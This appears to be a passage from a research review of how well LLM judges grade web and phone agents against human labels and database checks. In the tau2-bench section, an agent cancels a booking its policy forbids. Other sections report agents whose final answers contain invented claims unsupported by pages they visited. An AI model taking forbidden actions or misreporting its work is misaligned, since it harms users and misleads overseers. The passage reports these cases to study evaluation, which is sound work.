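Adding the accessibility tree to the screenshot lowered precision from 64.5% to 62.1%. Lù and colleagues conclude that the extra information distracted the judge. That may be right, but the evidence is thin. With both inputs, the judge recognised about 10 more successes and wrongly passed about 20 more failures, so it was more lenient as well as slightly less accurate. The experiment also used only one small judge model. The result is a reason to test whether more input helps rather than assume it does, but it does not show that page structure generally hurts.

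### Online-Mind2Web and WebJudge

Xue and colleagues' benchmark, Online-Mind2Web, has 300 tasks on 136 live websites and no programmed checks. The team ran six agents on every task and had people label all 1,800 runs. Three of the agents, SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, used the August 2024 version of GPT-4o. Two were versions of Anthropic's Claude Computer Use, one with Claude 3.5 Sonnet from October 2024 and the other with Claude 3.7 Sonnet from February 2025. The sixth was Operator, a browser agent that OpenAI released in January 2025.

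Operator's runs often contained more than 100 screenshots, so WebJudge selects the relevant ones before its final call. In the first step, the judge model lists only the requirements that the task states. For one task, finding the lowest-priced Samsung or LG monitors between 27 and 32 inches with a 4K IPS display, these would be the brand, size, resolution, panel type and price. The prompt turns words like "lowest" into a requirement to use the website's sorting function. In the second step, the model rates and describes each screenshot. These notes go to the final call, along with the task, the requirements, the list of actions and the selected screenshots.

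WebJudge's instructions for the last step are strict about how the agent does the task. Three agents typed the whole monitor request into a search box as one query. This counts as a failure even if the results look right, because a keyword search cannot guarantee that every result meets the requirements. Other rules are more lenient, and an agent that takes the right steps but finds no match still succeeds.

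With o4-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from April 2025, WebJudge agreed with people on 85.7% of the runs. Its pass rates differed from the human pass rates by 3.8 percentage points on average. Xue and colleagues give the pass rates and agreement for each agent, so readers can calculate how many runs WebJudge wrongly passed and how many it wrongly failed.

| Agent | People | WebJudge | Agreement | Wrong passes | Wrong failures |
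|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SeeAct | 30.7% | 30.0% | 85.3% | 21 | 23 |
| Agent-E | 28.0% | 27.0% | 86.3% | 19 | 22 |
| Browser Use | 30.0% | 26.0% | 89.3% | 10 | 22 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.5 | 29.0% | 24.0% | 87.0% | 12 | 27 |
| Claude Computer Use 3.7 | 56.3% | 47.3% | 82.3% | 13 | 40 |
| Operator | 61.3% | 58.3% | 83.7% | 20 | 29 |

The small average gap depends a good deal on errors cancelling out. WebJudge's score for SeeAct is less than a point from the human score, although it misjudged 44 of the agent's 300 runs. Over all six agents, WebJudge wrongly passed about 9% of the failures and wrongly failed about 23% of the successes. It scored every agent too low, with the largest error for Claude Computer Use 3.7, so Operator's lead over that agent was 11 points under WebJudge, compared with 5 under the human labels.

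The judge agreed with human labels least often on the two strongest agents, but it was not necessarily least useful there. A judge that marked every run as a failure would match the human labels on 72% of Agent-E's runs but only 39% of Operator's. Compared with that baseline, 83.7% agreement on Operator is a better result than 86.3% on Agent-E.

With GPT-4o instead of o4-mini, WebJudge scored all six agents too high, by 7.8 points on average, and agreement fell to 83.6%. The prompts and runs were the same, so changing the judge model alone turned an understatement of the agents' success into an overstatement.

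Xue and colleagues also trained a small model to rate the screenshots, because paying for a separate call for each one is expensive on long runs. This version, WebJudge-7B, still uses a larger model for the first and last steps. It agreed with people on 87.0% of the runs, with an average gap of 3.9 points. The small model was trained on ratings of runs by SeeAct, Browser Use and Claude Computer Use 3.5. On the three agents outside its training data, average agreement was 86.0%, compared with 84.1% for WebJudge with o4-mini alone, so the improvement extended to new agents.

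### Other judges on long runs

WebJudge's advantage over older designs was mostly in judging the stronger agents. When both judges used o4-mini, Pan and colleagues' judge, which looks only at the last screenshot, agreed with human labels 85.7% of the time on Agent-E, compared with 86.3% for WebJudge. It was 10 points behind on Operator and 14 points behind on Claude Computer Use 3.7. The judge from the WebVoyager benchmark, which receives the screenshots and the agent's final answer, averaged 78.7% when also using o4-mini, across the five agents that return such an answer. Xue and colleagues attribute many of the failed runs it marked as successful to invented claims in those answers.

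Both older judges' agreement with human labels fell steeply as Operator's runs got longer, while WebJudge's stayed fairly high up to 80 steps. This supports the idea of selecting screenshots, but longer runs are also more likely to be failures, since Operator took nearly twice as many steps on tasks it failed as on those it completed. A judge that passes failures too easily will therefore do worse on long runs even if it has no trouble with the length itself.

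### Testing WebJudge on the AgentRewardBench runs

Xue and colleagues then tested WebJudge on AgentRewardBench, where another team had chosen the tasks and written the labels. With o4-mini, its precision was 82.0%, compared with 69.8% for the best earlier judge. They present this as evidence that the method works beyond their own benchmark, though the recall figures are much less encouraging.

| Grader | Precision | Recall | Overall pass rate |
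|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 27% |
| Simple judge, GPT-4o, accessibility tree | 69.8% | 83.1% | 32% |
| WebJudge, GPT-4o | 73.7% | 71.2% | 26% |
| WebJudge-7B | 75.7% | 58.0% | 20% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 82.0% | 47.8% | 16% |
| Programmed checks | 83.8% | 55.9% | 18% |

The pass rates in the last column follow from the precision and recall. WebJudge with o4-mini missed more than half of the successes, and on WorkArena++ it identified 9 of 52. On WebArena, its pass rate for the Claude agent was 33.3%, compared with 55.1% from human labels. Across the agents and three of the benchmarks, its pass rates differed from the human ones by 10.5 points on average. The programmed checks, whose undercounting was one of the main findings of AgentRewardBench, were off by 9.8 points.

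The same judge with the same model had a gap of 3.8 points on one set of runs and 10.5 on the other. Its recall was about 77% on its original benchmark and 48% on AgentRewardBench. The tasks, agents, annotators and prompt all differed. For AgentRewardBench, Xue's team used a general-purpose prompt that left out two of the lenient rules, including the one about searches that find nothing, and added a rule that an agent fails if it repeats itself without making progress. These changes would make the judge stricter, but they cannot fully explain the lower recall, because GPT-4o had a recall of 71.2% with the same prompt.

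The choice between o4-mini and GPT-4o depends on how the verdicts will be used. o4-mini is better for a developer selecting good runs to train an agent on, who can accept losing half of the successes if few failures get through. A benchmark that publishes a pass rate would be closer to the human figure with GPT-4o. However, GPT-4o's overall pass rate of 26% is close to the human 27% only because about 75 failures judged as successes nearly offset about 85 successes judged as failures. For individual agents on individual benchmarks, its scores were off by 5.9 points on average.

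### Newer agents and newer judge models

Researchers still use the 2025 figures, although they now test stronger agents. *Avenir-Web* (2026) uses WebJudge with o4-mini to score an agent built on Gemini 3 Pro. To support the judge, it cites the 85.7% agreement and the 3.8-point gap, but Xue's team measured both on agents from 2024 and early 2025. The previous section showed that WebJudge's error rates can be quite different for other agents.

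Many evaluations have also replaced the judge model. *FocusMem* runs WebJudge's original steps with Gemini 3.1 Pro and gives it at most 50 screenshots. *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation*, which adapts the AgentRewardBench judge to phones, uses GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash among its judge models. The agreement with human labels measured for the old model no longer applies, so someone has to label runs again.

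*StructAgent* (2026) compared a WebJudge-style judge using Qwen3.5-27B with human labels on 150 runs. The judge agreed with the human labels on 129 runs (86%), wrongly passed 7 and wrongly failed 14. Xue's team got almost the same result with o4-mini, including the tendency to score too low.

*WebRetriever* (2026) introduced a judge called NavEval and reports that it agreed with the human labels on 97.0% of the Online-Mind2Web runs by SeeAct, Agent-E and Browser Use, compared with 87.0% for WebJudge with o4-mini. NavEval uses Claude Sonnet 4.5 and also examines the requests that the browser sent to the website, which can show whether a filter took effect when a screenshot leaves it unclear. Since the model and the evidence both changed, the comparison does not show which mattered more. The three agents are also among the weaker ones, with success rates of about 30%, so the result does not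 show how well NavEval judges Operator's long runs.

WebJudge agreed with human graders less often on newer agents, though the test was also harder. *Ego2Web* (Yu, Shu and colleagues, 2026) has 500 tasks that begin with a video filmed from a person's point of view. For example, the agent might have to identify a toaster in the video and find one in the same colour online. The six agents tested included ones built on GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash. WebJudge agreed with human graders on 78.4% of the runs when it used GPT-4o and 76.1% when it used Gemini 2.5 Pro.

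WebJudge is not given the video, so it often cannot identify the toaster the task refers to. When Yu and colleagues added the relevant part of the video and kept a similar three-step design, agreement with human labels rose to 84.0% and 80.8%. They also point out that agreement looks better for agents that mostly fail. Human raters marked only 26.4% of runs by the agent built on Claude 3.7 Sonnet as successful. WebJudge with GPT-4o agreed with them on 74.2% of the agent's runs, barely more than the 73.6% a judge would reach by marking every run as failed.

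*To Jev or Not to Jev* tested current judge models on AgentRewardBench in November 2026. The sample had 292 runs, and people had marked 92 of them (32%) as successful. The judges estimated the probability that each run had succeeded, and the study counted an estimate of 50% or higher as a pass.

| Judge model | Precision | Recall | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 88.9% | 34.8% | 12% |
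| GPT-5.6, no reasoning | 77.3% | 63.0% | 26% |
| GPT-5.6, with reasoning | 81.1% | 65.2% | 25% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, with reasoning | 89.3% | 54.3% | 19% |

All four judges exceeded 70% precision, which none of Lù and colleagues' 12 judges had reached. All four also scored the agents too low, whereas the earlier GPT-4o judge had scored them too high. Replacing GPT-4o with Opus 5.5 as the judge could therefore lower an agent's score sharply, as in the earlier example of the WebVoyager judge.

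Recall may be low partly because these judges had no screenshots. Almost a third of the runs were from VisualWebArena, where success often depends on what something looks like. The 50% threshold also lowers recall. Given a random successful run and a random failed run, Opus 5.5 gives the successful one the higher probability about 93% of the time, so it can tell the two apart much better than its recall of 54.3% suggests. A lower threshold would recover some of the missed successes but also pass more failed runs. Choosing that threshold would again require labelled runs.

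### Errors in the human labels

Some disagreements between judges and people are the people's mistakes. AgentRewardBench annotators agreed with each other 89.3% of the time. If they made mistakes independently and at the same rate, each was wrong about 5.7% of the time, and a perfect judge would agree with a single annotator only about 94% of the time. This estimate is rough because the second annotator labeled only the GPT-4o agent's runs on WebArena. That benchmark contributed 100 tasks, so the 89.3% has a margin of error of about six points either way. Lù and colleagues had annotators discuss unclear cases, which should have removed some mistakes from the final labels.

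Annotators can't correct an error through discussion if the same evidence misled all of them. The AgentRewardBench annotators could open the website when the screenshots were not enough. The Online-Mind2Web annotators worked from the task, the list of actions and the screenshots, which is nearly the same material that WebJudge receives. If a hotel's website shows a booking as cancelled but the cancellation never goes through, the annotator and the judge will both label the run a success, and their shared error will count as agreement.

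People also have to decide what counts as success. Xue and colleagues wrote WebJudge's rules and were responsible for the human labels on their own benchmark, so some of the agreement there may reflect a shared view that, for instance, a range filter has to match the request exactly. Another team might accept a slightly wider range if the agent then chose a suitable car. Such a difference could be one reason WebJudge missed so many more successes when compared with Lù and colleagues' labels, although nobody has tested this by having both teams label the same runs.

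Human labels are still the most direct way to measure how far a judge's score is from the one careful people would give the same runs. They do not show why one judge is closer to those labels than another, since two judges usually differ in model, prompt and inputs at once. When people and judges see only the screen, their agreement also cannot confirm that an action, such as cancelling a room, took effect.

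## Judges compared with human labels on phone tasks and in benchmarks of 2026

*Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* tests six judge methods with each of five judge models on the same phone tasks, using a test set called MobileJudgeBench. Comparing the 30 combinations makes it possible to separate the effect of the judge model from the effect of the rest of the judge's design.

The set has 931 runs on 289 tasks from six Android benchmarks. The runs were produced by four agents, built on GPT-5-mini, Qwen2.5-VL-72B, Llama 3.3 70B and UI-TARS-72B, a model trained to operate screens. Nine graduate students labelled the runs using the screenshots, the actions and the agent's reasoning, with two to four students per run. Pairs of students agreed 88.4% of the time, and they settled disagreements by discussion. They marked 492 runs (53%) as successful. In AgentRewardBench, the share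 was 27%.

### Six methods with five judge models

Five of the methods come from earlier benchmarks, including two from A3. The sixth is a plain judge that the team wrote for comparison. The table gives the percentage of runs on which each combination matched the human label.

| Method | What the judge receives | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5-mini | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | GLM-4.6V |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
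| Plain judge | Actions and up to 48 screenshots | 90.9 | 90.8 | 86.0 | 85.7 | 84.9 |
| SPA-Bench | All screenshots, with taps marked | 89.8 | 90.6 | 84.7 | 80.1 | 82.2 |
| AgentRewardBench | Last screenshot, its elements, summary of steps | 89.3 | 82.8 | 87.2 | 84.9 | 86.1 |
| AndroidArena | Actions and screen contents as text | 87.7 | 88.2 | 79.0 | 84.6 | 83.9 |
| A3, sub-goals | Screenshots, checked against sub-goals the model lists first | 83.7 | 78.1 | 81.3 | 80.0 | 81.9 |
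| A3, final state | Last screenshot and its element tree | 83.8 | 76.4 | 78.4 | 81.5 | 78.1 |

The plain judge did best with three of the models and came within 1.2 points of the best method with the other two, probably in part because phone runs are short. Only 12 of the 931 runs had more than 48 screenshots, so the plain judge nearly always saw the whole run. Even when given just eight evenly spaced screenshots, it was right 89.6% of the time with GPT-5-mini. The A3 final-state method discards everything before the last screen. Its sub-goal version keeps the earlier screens, but the model can list a sub-goal the task does not need and then fail the agent for skipping it. With GPT-5-mini, that version missed 36% of the successes.

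The legibility of screenshots mattered more than their number. At about the same cost, GPT-5-mini was 91.2% accurate with 16 larger screenshots and 86.6% with 192 tiny ones.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the elaborate methods. SPA-Bench normally starts by matching the last screen against handwritten key items, but the team left that stage out because those items exist only for SPA-Bench's own tasks. As with WebJudge, the team that wrote the plain prompt also ran the labelling.

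Across all 30 combinations of method and model, the method explains 49% of the variance in accuracy and the model 21%. Most of the method's share comes from the two A3 versions, which scored badly. Without them, the method explains 11% and the model 49%. Dropping methods because they scored badly is bound to shrink the method's share, so the second split applies only when choosing among methods that already work reasonably well. The remaining 40% in that split depends on which model is paired with which method. GPT-5-mini gained almost 8 points when switched from the AgentRewardBench method to SPA-Bench's, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost 2.5.

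The best combination, the plain judge with Gemini 3 Flash, had a precision of 87.6%. None of the 12 judges in the original AgentRewardBench study reached 70%, but most of that difference comes from the higher share of successful runs in the phone data. The published figures imply that the phone judge wrongly passed about 15% of the failures, slightly more than the 13% for the best web judge. If only 27% of the phone runs had succeeded, the phone judge's precision would also have been about 70%. The main improvement was in recall, which was 96% compared with 83%.

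### Two judge models with opposite mistakes

The team looked for runs that at least four of the five borrowed methods misjudged when using the same model. They found 48 with GPT-5-mini, including 30 successes that the judges marked as failures. With Qwen they found 78, including 71 failures that the judges marked as successes.

GPT-5-mini's most common mistake was to rely too much on the last screen. In one run, the agent created the requested folder and then moved to another screen, and the judges concluded that it had not created the folder. The judges also applied stricter definitions of success than the benchmark did. One task was to "start chatting," which the benchmark counts as done when a new conversation is open, but the judges required a sent message.

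Qwen's mistakes were mostly overlooking conditions in the task or accepting half-finished work. An agent asked for the nearest car park opened one from the search results, and no judge checked whether it was the nearest. In another run, the right text was on the screen in a note, but the agent had never saved the note.

GPT-5-mini's strictness depended on the method. The published figures imply about 187 wrong failures and 32 wrong passes with the A3 final-state method, but 24 wrong failures and 62 wrong passes with the plain judge, which made it lenient overall. Switching a benchmark to GPT-5-mini therefore won't necessarily lower its scores.

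### Which accuracy figures predict a usable score

The team also tested whether judges that do well on individual runs produce better benchmark results. They counted each agent on each of the six benchmarks as a separate entry, which gave 24 human pass rates. For each of the 30 judges, they measured how closely its ranking of the entries matched the human ranking and how far its pass rates were from the human pass rates on average. The table shows five of the judges. A rank correlation of 1 means the judge's ranking is identical to the human ranking.

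| Judge | Accuracy | Precision | Recall | Rank correlation | Average error in pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain, Gemini 3 Flash | 90.9% | 87.6% | 96.3% | 0.97 | 6.4 points |
| AgentRewardBench, Gemini 3 Flash | 89.3% | 88.6% | 91.7% | 0.97 | 4.0 points |
| AndroidArena, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 79.0% | 91.1% | 66.9% | 0.69 | 14.8 points |
| A3 sub-goals, GPT-5-mini | 78.1% | 92.3% | 63.8% | 0.90 | 15.9 points |
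| SPA-Bench, Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 80.1% | 73.3% | 98.2% | 0.92 | 17.3 points |

Accuracy predicted the ranking well, with a correlation of 0.89 across the 30 judges. F1, which combines precision and recall, did about equally well at 0.90. Balanced accuracy, the average of the share of successes a judge passes and the share of failures it fails, best predicted errors in the pass rate. Its correlation with the size of the error was −0.79, so judges with higher balanced accuracy tended to have smaller errors. The uncertainty ranges of these three measures overlap heavily, so the results give little reason to prefer one over another.

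Precision had a correlation of 0.00 with ranking quality and −0.22 with the pass-rate error, and neither was distinguishable from zero. In the table, the A3 judge had the highest precision of all 30 because it passed only clear successes, so it scored agents far too low. The SPA-Bench judge with Qwen had the lowest precision and scored them far too high. How well a judge ranks agents depends on whether it separates successes from failures and treats all agents alike, which precision alone does not measure.

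The plain judge with Gemini was the most accurate judge, but the AgentRewardBench method with the same model gave a more accurate pass rate. The plain judge made about 67 wrong passes and 18 wrong failures, while the AgentRewardBench method made about 58 and 41. The AgentRewardBench method made more mistakes in total, but its pass rate was closer to the human one because wrong failures offset more of its wrong passes.

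Even a rank correlation of 0.97 on this set does not show that a judge can separate two agents a few points apart, as leaderboard rankings usually require. The 24 human pass rates range from 14% to 89%, so most pairs of entries are easy to put in order. Some entries also have only 19 or 20 runs.

Precision may matter more when a judge's verdicts are used to train an agent. The team trained a 7-billion-parameter version of UI-TARS on Android tasks, with rewards from either a programmed check or the plain judge. GPT-5.2 and Qwen both judged these tasks with 88.8% accuracy, but GPT-5.2's precision was 93.7% and Qwen's was 80.2%. The best agent trained with GPT-5.2 completed 42.6% of the easy tasks, and the best trained with Qwen completed 39.9%. At the end of training, however, the two agents each completed 25.9% of the full set of tasks, so this is weak evidence for preferring the more precise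 judge.

### Benchmarks that checked their own judges

Several teams that published agent benchmarks in 2026 compared their own judges with human labels. Most of these judges grade a run against criteria written for each task, while the MobileJudgeBench judges receive only the task.

*iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) uses 26 imitation iPhone apps built around one fictional user, with matching messages, bank charges and bookings. The judge receives the screenshots, the actions, the agent's answer and a rubric with an average of 8.4 criteria. Four annotators split 128 runs, all by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.6. They graded each run on the same criteria and decided whether it had succeeded overall.

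*iPrefBench* (Ning, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) uses the same simulated phone to test agents on requests that leave out details, such as "book me my usual restaurant." The agent has to work out the missing details from the user's history or ask the user. The judge receives a rubric, the user's profile and any facts that only the user knows. Two annotators labelled 50 runs each, criterion by criterion. A run succeeds only if it meets every criterion.

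The criteria in *SkillForgeBench* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) cover both the finished work and the agent's procedure on professional tasks such as repairing a bibliography. The comparison with human judgments covers 941 decisions about single criteria, on 50 tasks attempted by an agent built on Claude Opus 4.8.

*EVIDENT* (Nam, Cho and colleagues, 2026) tests whether web agents have seen the evidence for their answers. One agent explained what the medical site WebMD says about burnout, but the explanation was not on any page it had opened. For each task, people wrote a short list of facts that the agent had to check, and the judge looks for these facts in the screenshots. The team compared the judge with human labels on 126 runs, chosen to cover both languages and all three kinds of task in the benchmark.

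| Benchmark | Labelled sample | Judge model | Agreement | Cohen's kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iOSWorld | 128 runs by one agent | GPT-5.4 Mini | 89% | 0.77 |
| iPrefBench | 100 runs | Claude Sonnet 5 | 97% | 0.94 |
| SkillForgeBench | 941 criteria, from runs by one agent | GPT-5.5 | 96% | 0.90–0.91 |
| EVIDENT | 126 runs | Qwen3-VL-235B | 91% | 0.86 |

The published figures imply a kappa of about 0.82 for the best judge on MobileJudgeBench, 0.69 for WebJudge with o4-mini on Online-Mind2Web and 0.66 for the GPT-4o judge on AgentRewardBench. By this measure, the iOSWorld judge is better than the web judges of 2025 but no better than the best phone judge that works without a rubric.

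The four kappas do not all measure the same thing. SkillForgeBench's kappa measures agreement on single criteria, but its main score counts a task as complete only if every criterion is met. The judge and the human disagreed on about 3.6% of criteria. If those disagreements were independent, about a quarter of tasks with eight criteria would have at least one. Some of these disagreements would not change the result, because the task would fail on another criterion. In the sample, the judge's completion scores were within two points of the human scores.

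EVIDENT's kappa of 0.86 probably measures agreement on more than success and failure. With 91% raw agreement, it implies a chance agreement of only 36%, which is too low for two graders who choose between two labels at similar rates. The benchmark uses four labels, which separate well-supported successes from two kinds of unsupported ones. Nam and colleagues found that the judge and people nearly always agreed on whether the task was done and differed mainly about the evidence, especially visual evidence.

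### Why the newer agreement figures are higher

The evidence for the obvious explanation, better judge models, is mixed. Jang and colleagues had five other models judge the same 128 runs. Gemini 3 Flash reached a kappa of 0.79 and the older GPT-5 mini 0.72, but the full-size GPT-5.4 reached only 0.51. GPT-5.4 wrongly failed 27 runs and wrongly passed one, giving the agent a pass rate of 20%. Those error counts imply that people passed 41% of the runs, although the paper also reports a human pass rate of 35%.

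SkillForgeBench shows a similar drop with a different judge model. When the Opus 4.8 agent had written instructions for the procedure, it fully completed 52% of the 50 tasks with GPT-5.5 as the judge, close to the 54% from human labels, but only 30% with Claude Sonnet 5.5 as the judge. The three agents that Li and colleagues re-scored stayed in the same order. A recent model and a detailed rubric are evidently not enough to produce scores close to the human ones.

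How a judge receives its evidence can matter more than the choice among good models. EVIDENT's judge writes down what each screenshot shows, then compares the agent's claims with those notes. It agreed with people 89% to 97% of the time, depending on the length of the run. When the same model judged the same runs directly from the images, it agreed with people 58% to 72% of the time. MobileJudgeBench's plain judge did well with unprocessed screenshots, so writing notes first may help more on long web runs, or with the particular model, than on short phone runs.

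Task-specific criteria probably help, because they define success in advance. However, none of these teams compared the same judge with and without its rubric against the same human labels. The studies also cannot separate the rubric's effect on the judge from its effect on the annotators. In iOSWorld and iPrefBench, people graded runs against the same criteria as the judge, which should raise agreement even if the criteria are wrong. If a rubric for a hotel booking omitted the date, the annotator and the judge could both tick every item for a room on the wrong night. Having people grade the same runs after reading only the user's request would show how often this happens.

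iOSWorld and iPrefBench use the same apps and fictional user, and both gave the rubric to the annotators, so neither the setting nor the shared rubric can explain why one kappa is 0.77 and the other 0.94. Chance is also unlikely to explain the gap, since the margins of error are roughly 0.11 and 0.07 even with small samples. The judge models, the tasks and the information given to the judge do differ. iPrefBench gives its judge the user's profile and the intended values, which work much like an answer key. The iOSWorld judge has to work out from the screenshots whether, for instance, the agent correctly identified the user's most common commute. It disagreed with people on about 15% of criteria about reporting an answer, but on none of the 27 about tapping or selecting something.

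iPrefBench fails a run if the agent fails any criterion, which also helps the judge and annotators agree on overall results. They disagreed on 4.3% of the criteria, which would be about 21 disagreements in 100 runs with five criteria each. Only three runs got a different overall result, because a disputed criterion doesn't change the result when the agent has failed another one.

A judge tested on only a few agents can look more reliable than it is. Jang and colleagues later labelled 32 runs by an agent built on Gemini 3 Flash and 32 by one built on GPT-5.4 Mini. Agreement between the judge and the human labels fell from 89% on the original set to 75% for the Gemini agent and 81% for the GPT agent, and kappa fell from 0.77 to 0.49 and 0.60. With 32 runs per agent, each agreement figure has a margin of error of about 15 points, and the annotators had less preparation than for the original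 set. The drop is still a reason not to assume a kappa of 0.77 for every agent on the leaderboard.

The iOSWorld and iPrefBench annotators also labelled separate runs, so neither benchmark measures how often two annotators agree. The iOSWorld judge's kappa with individual annotators ranged from 0.64 to 0.92, which could reflect differences in how strict the annotators were or how hard their runs were. Several people labelled each MobileJudgeBench run, so its lower figures are easier to interpret.

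### Criteria arranged as a tree

*Mind2Web 2* (Gou, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark for agents that research questions on the live web, builds a separate judge for each task and arranges the criteria in a tree rather than a list. For a request to find three hotels in Lisbon with a pool for under €150, the tree could have a branch for each hotel, with separate checks for the price, the pool and whether the linked page confirms them. A language model performs the individual checks, and code combines the results into a score for the whole task. Some checks are essential, so a hotel without a pool would fail its entire branch even if the price was right.

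This makes each decision easier and shows where a run failed. It also lets the benchmark give partial credit, which an all-or-nothing checklist does not allow. But someone has to design a tree for every task, and a missing branch would not show up in the agreement between people and the model on the individual checks.

### Combining a rubric with a record of what changed

*MM-ToolSandBox* (Ma, Feng and colleagues, 2026) combines rubric-based judges with programmed checks. Its agents receive photos or screenshots during a conversation and use software tools to act on them, for example by adding the right number of items to a shopping cart. Code compares the environment before and after the run to check for the changes the task should have produced. One LLM judge assesses whether the agent completed the task correctly, and another checks that the simulated user behaved coherently. The programmed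 check can catch an item missing from the cart even if the conversation suggests it was added.

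## Judges compared with the recorded result of the agent's actions

Some benchmarks run their own database, so researchers can check a judge's verdict against what the agent changed. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) did this with tau2-bench, the successor to τ-bench. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer of an airline or a shop and uses software tools to look up and change records. A policy document sets out which changes the agent may make.

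Im ran agents built on GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini on 90 tasks, with 24 runs per task, and scored all 2,160 runs in four ways:

- The database comparison is the benchmark's own programmed check. It compares the final database and the required actions with a stored correct version.
- The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, reads the customer's situation, the conversation and the tool calls. It receives neither the stored answer nor the policy.
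- The judge with the policy is the same model with the same material plus the policy document.
- The write check uses no language model. A write is any change to the database. The check compares whether the task calls for a write with whether one happened, and passes the run if the two match.

In one run, a customer asks the airline's agent to cancel a booking that the policy does not allow it to cancel. The agent should refuse, but it cancels the booking, and the software does not stop it. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) notes the policy document's warning that the booking system does not check the cancellation rules.

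The database comparison fails this run because the booking should still be active. The write check also fails it, because the agent made a write in a task that called for none. The judge is given a conversation that ends politely with the customer's request fulfilled, and passes it. Giving the judge the policy document does not seem to help with such cases. People confirmed 11 forbidden writes in a sample of the runs, and the judge with the policy passed all of them.

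### Consistent verdicts that say little about success

The judge graded every run twice and gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the database comparison on only 56.2% of runs. The published figures imply these counts:

| | Database comparison passes | Database comparison fails | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 1,136 | 929 | 2,065 |
| Judge fails | 17 | 78 | 95 |
| Total | 1,153 | 1,007 | 2,160 |

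The judge passed 92.3% of the runs that the database comparison failed. Its overall pass rate would have been 95.6%, compared with 53.4% from the database. The judge agreed with the database on 56.2% of runs, barely more than the 53.4% agreement it would have reached by passing every run, and Cohen's kappa is only about 0.07.

A judge that passes nearly every run will usually agree with itself by chance alone. Two graders who each passed 95% of runs at random would give the same verdict on about 90% of them. Kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, is about 0.8 for the judge's two verdicts on each run. The judge was therefore responding quite reliably to something in the transcripts, but its verdicts had little to do with whether the database ended up correct.

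The judge's agreement with the database ranged from 48.8% for the GPT-4.1 mini agent on airline tasks to 68.3% for the GPT-4.1 agent on retail tasks. Because the judge was so lenient, this difference probably reflects how often each agent succeeded more than how well the judge distinguished success from failure.

### What people said about the same runs

The database comparison can also be wrong, so Im and a colleague each labelled 120 of the runs. They saw the policy and the full transcript, but not the stored answers or any grader's verdict. For each run, they decided whether the agent had handled the task correctly, whether it had followed the policy, and whether it had been right to change the database or leave it alone. The sample did not include every kind of run in proportion, so Im weighted the results to estimate figures for all 2,160 runs.

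Humans labeled whether the agent had handled the task correctly in each run. The database comparison matched their labels on 81.8% of runs, the write check on 76.6%, and the judge on 58.4%, or 62.2% with the policy.

Im's "false pass" figure of 39.9% for the judge is a percentage of all runs, not just of failed ones. It counts runs that people marked as failures but the judge passed. People marked 43.2% of runs as failures, so the judge passed about 92% of the failures. This is the false pass rate in the usual sense, and it happens to be almost the same as the figure from the database comparison. The judge also passed about 97% of the successes. Because the two rates are so close, a Rogan-Gladen correction would magnify any error in the judge's score about twentyfold.

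Im then had two stronger models judge the 120 labelled runs. The main judge had received transcripts with each tool result cut to 600 characters, so this test used full ones. The table's first three columns of figures concern whether the agent handled the task correctly, with error rates converted to shares of failed and successful runs. A fully correct run is one that people approved on all three questions.

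| Grader | Agreement with people | False pass rate | False fail rate | Forbidden writes passed (of 11) | Fully correct runs failed (of 55) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 60.4% | 89% | 2% | 10 | 1 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, with policy | 61.5% | 89% | 0% | 11 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 61.7% | 77% | 9% | 9 | 4 |
| GPT-4.1, with policy | 61.5% | 79% | 8% | 10 | 3 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 73.7% | 30% | 23% | 6 | 11 |
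| GPT-5.6 Sol, with policy | 58.0% | 0% | 74% | 0 | 40 |
| Write check | 76.6% | 50% | 3% | 0 | 2 |
| Database comparison | 81.8% | 16% | 20% | 0 | 9 |

Full transcripts made little difference to GPT-4.1 mini, and the larger GPT-4.1 was not much better. GPT-5.6 Sol, a newer reasoning model, was clearly better without the policy. It misjudged more than a quarter of the runs, but its pass rate would have been almost exactly right because wrong passes and wrong failures each made up about 13% of all runs.

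### The 11 forbidden writes

Without the policy, GPT-5.6 Sol passed 6 of the 11 forbidden writes. With the policy, it passed none of them, but it also failed 40 of the 55 fully correct runs. A judge that fails most runs will catch most forbidden writes even if it cannot recognise them.

Mohammadi (2026), in *trajectory-judge*, inserted faults into correct runs at a simulated support desk. One judge saw only the customer's request and the agent's final reply. Four types of fault left the reply unchanged, so this judge could not have detected them. It still flagged between 34% and 76% of them, and it flagged the original, fault-free runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts the share of clean runs a judge flags from the share of faulty runs it flags. When told to check each step, the same model flagged every fault of those four types and none of the 100 clean runs.

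The policy made GPT-5.6 Sol a much stricter judge but hardly better at telling forbidden writes from fully correct runs. With the policy, it marked 100% of the forbidden writes and 73% of the fully correct runs as failed, a difference of 27 percentage points. Without the policy, the figures were 45% and 20%, a difference of 25 points. Eleven forbidden writes are too few for a precise comparison, but the 40 correct runs wrongly marked as failed are a serious problem regardless.

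The write check was guaranteed to catch all 11 forbidden writes, because Im counted a run as one only if the task called for no write and one happened, which is what the check detects. It caught only 24 of the 53 runs in which people thought the agent had made the wrong decision about changing the database. In 25 of the 29 it missed, the agent made a change when one was needed but got its content or timing wrong. The database comparison caught 40 of the 53.

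In runs without added safeguards, forbidden writes occurred 19.3% of the time on the airline tasks but only 0.8% of the time on the retail tasks. Im suggests this is because the airline tasks include many requests that the agent should refuse. A judge that misses forbidden writes could therefore seem adequate on the retail tasks but be badly wrong on the airline tasks.

### How much weight the study can bear

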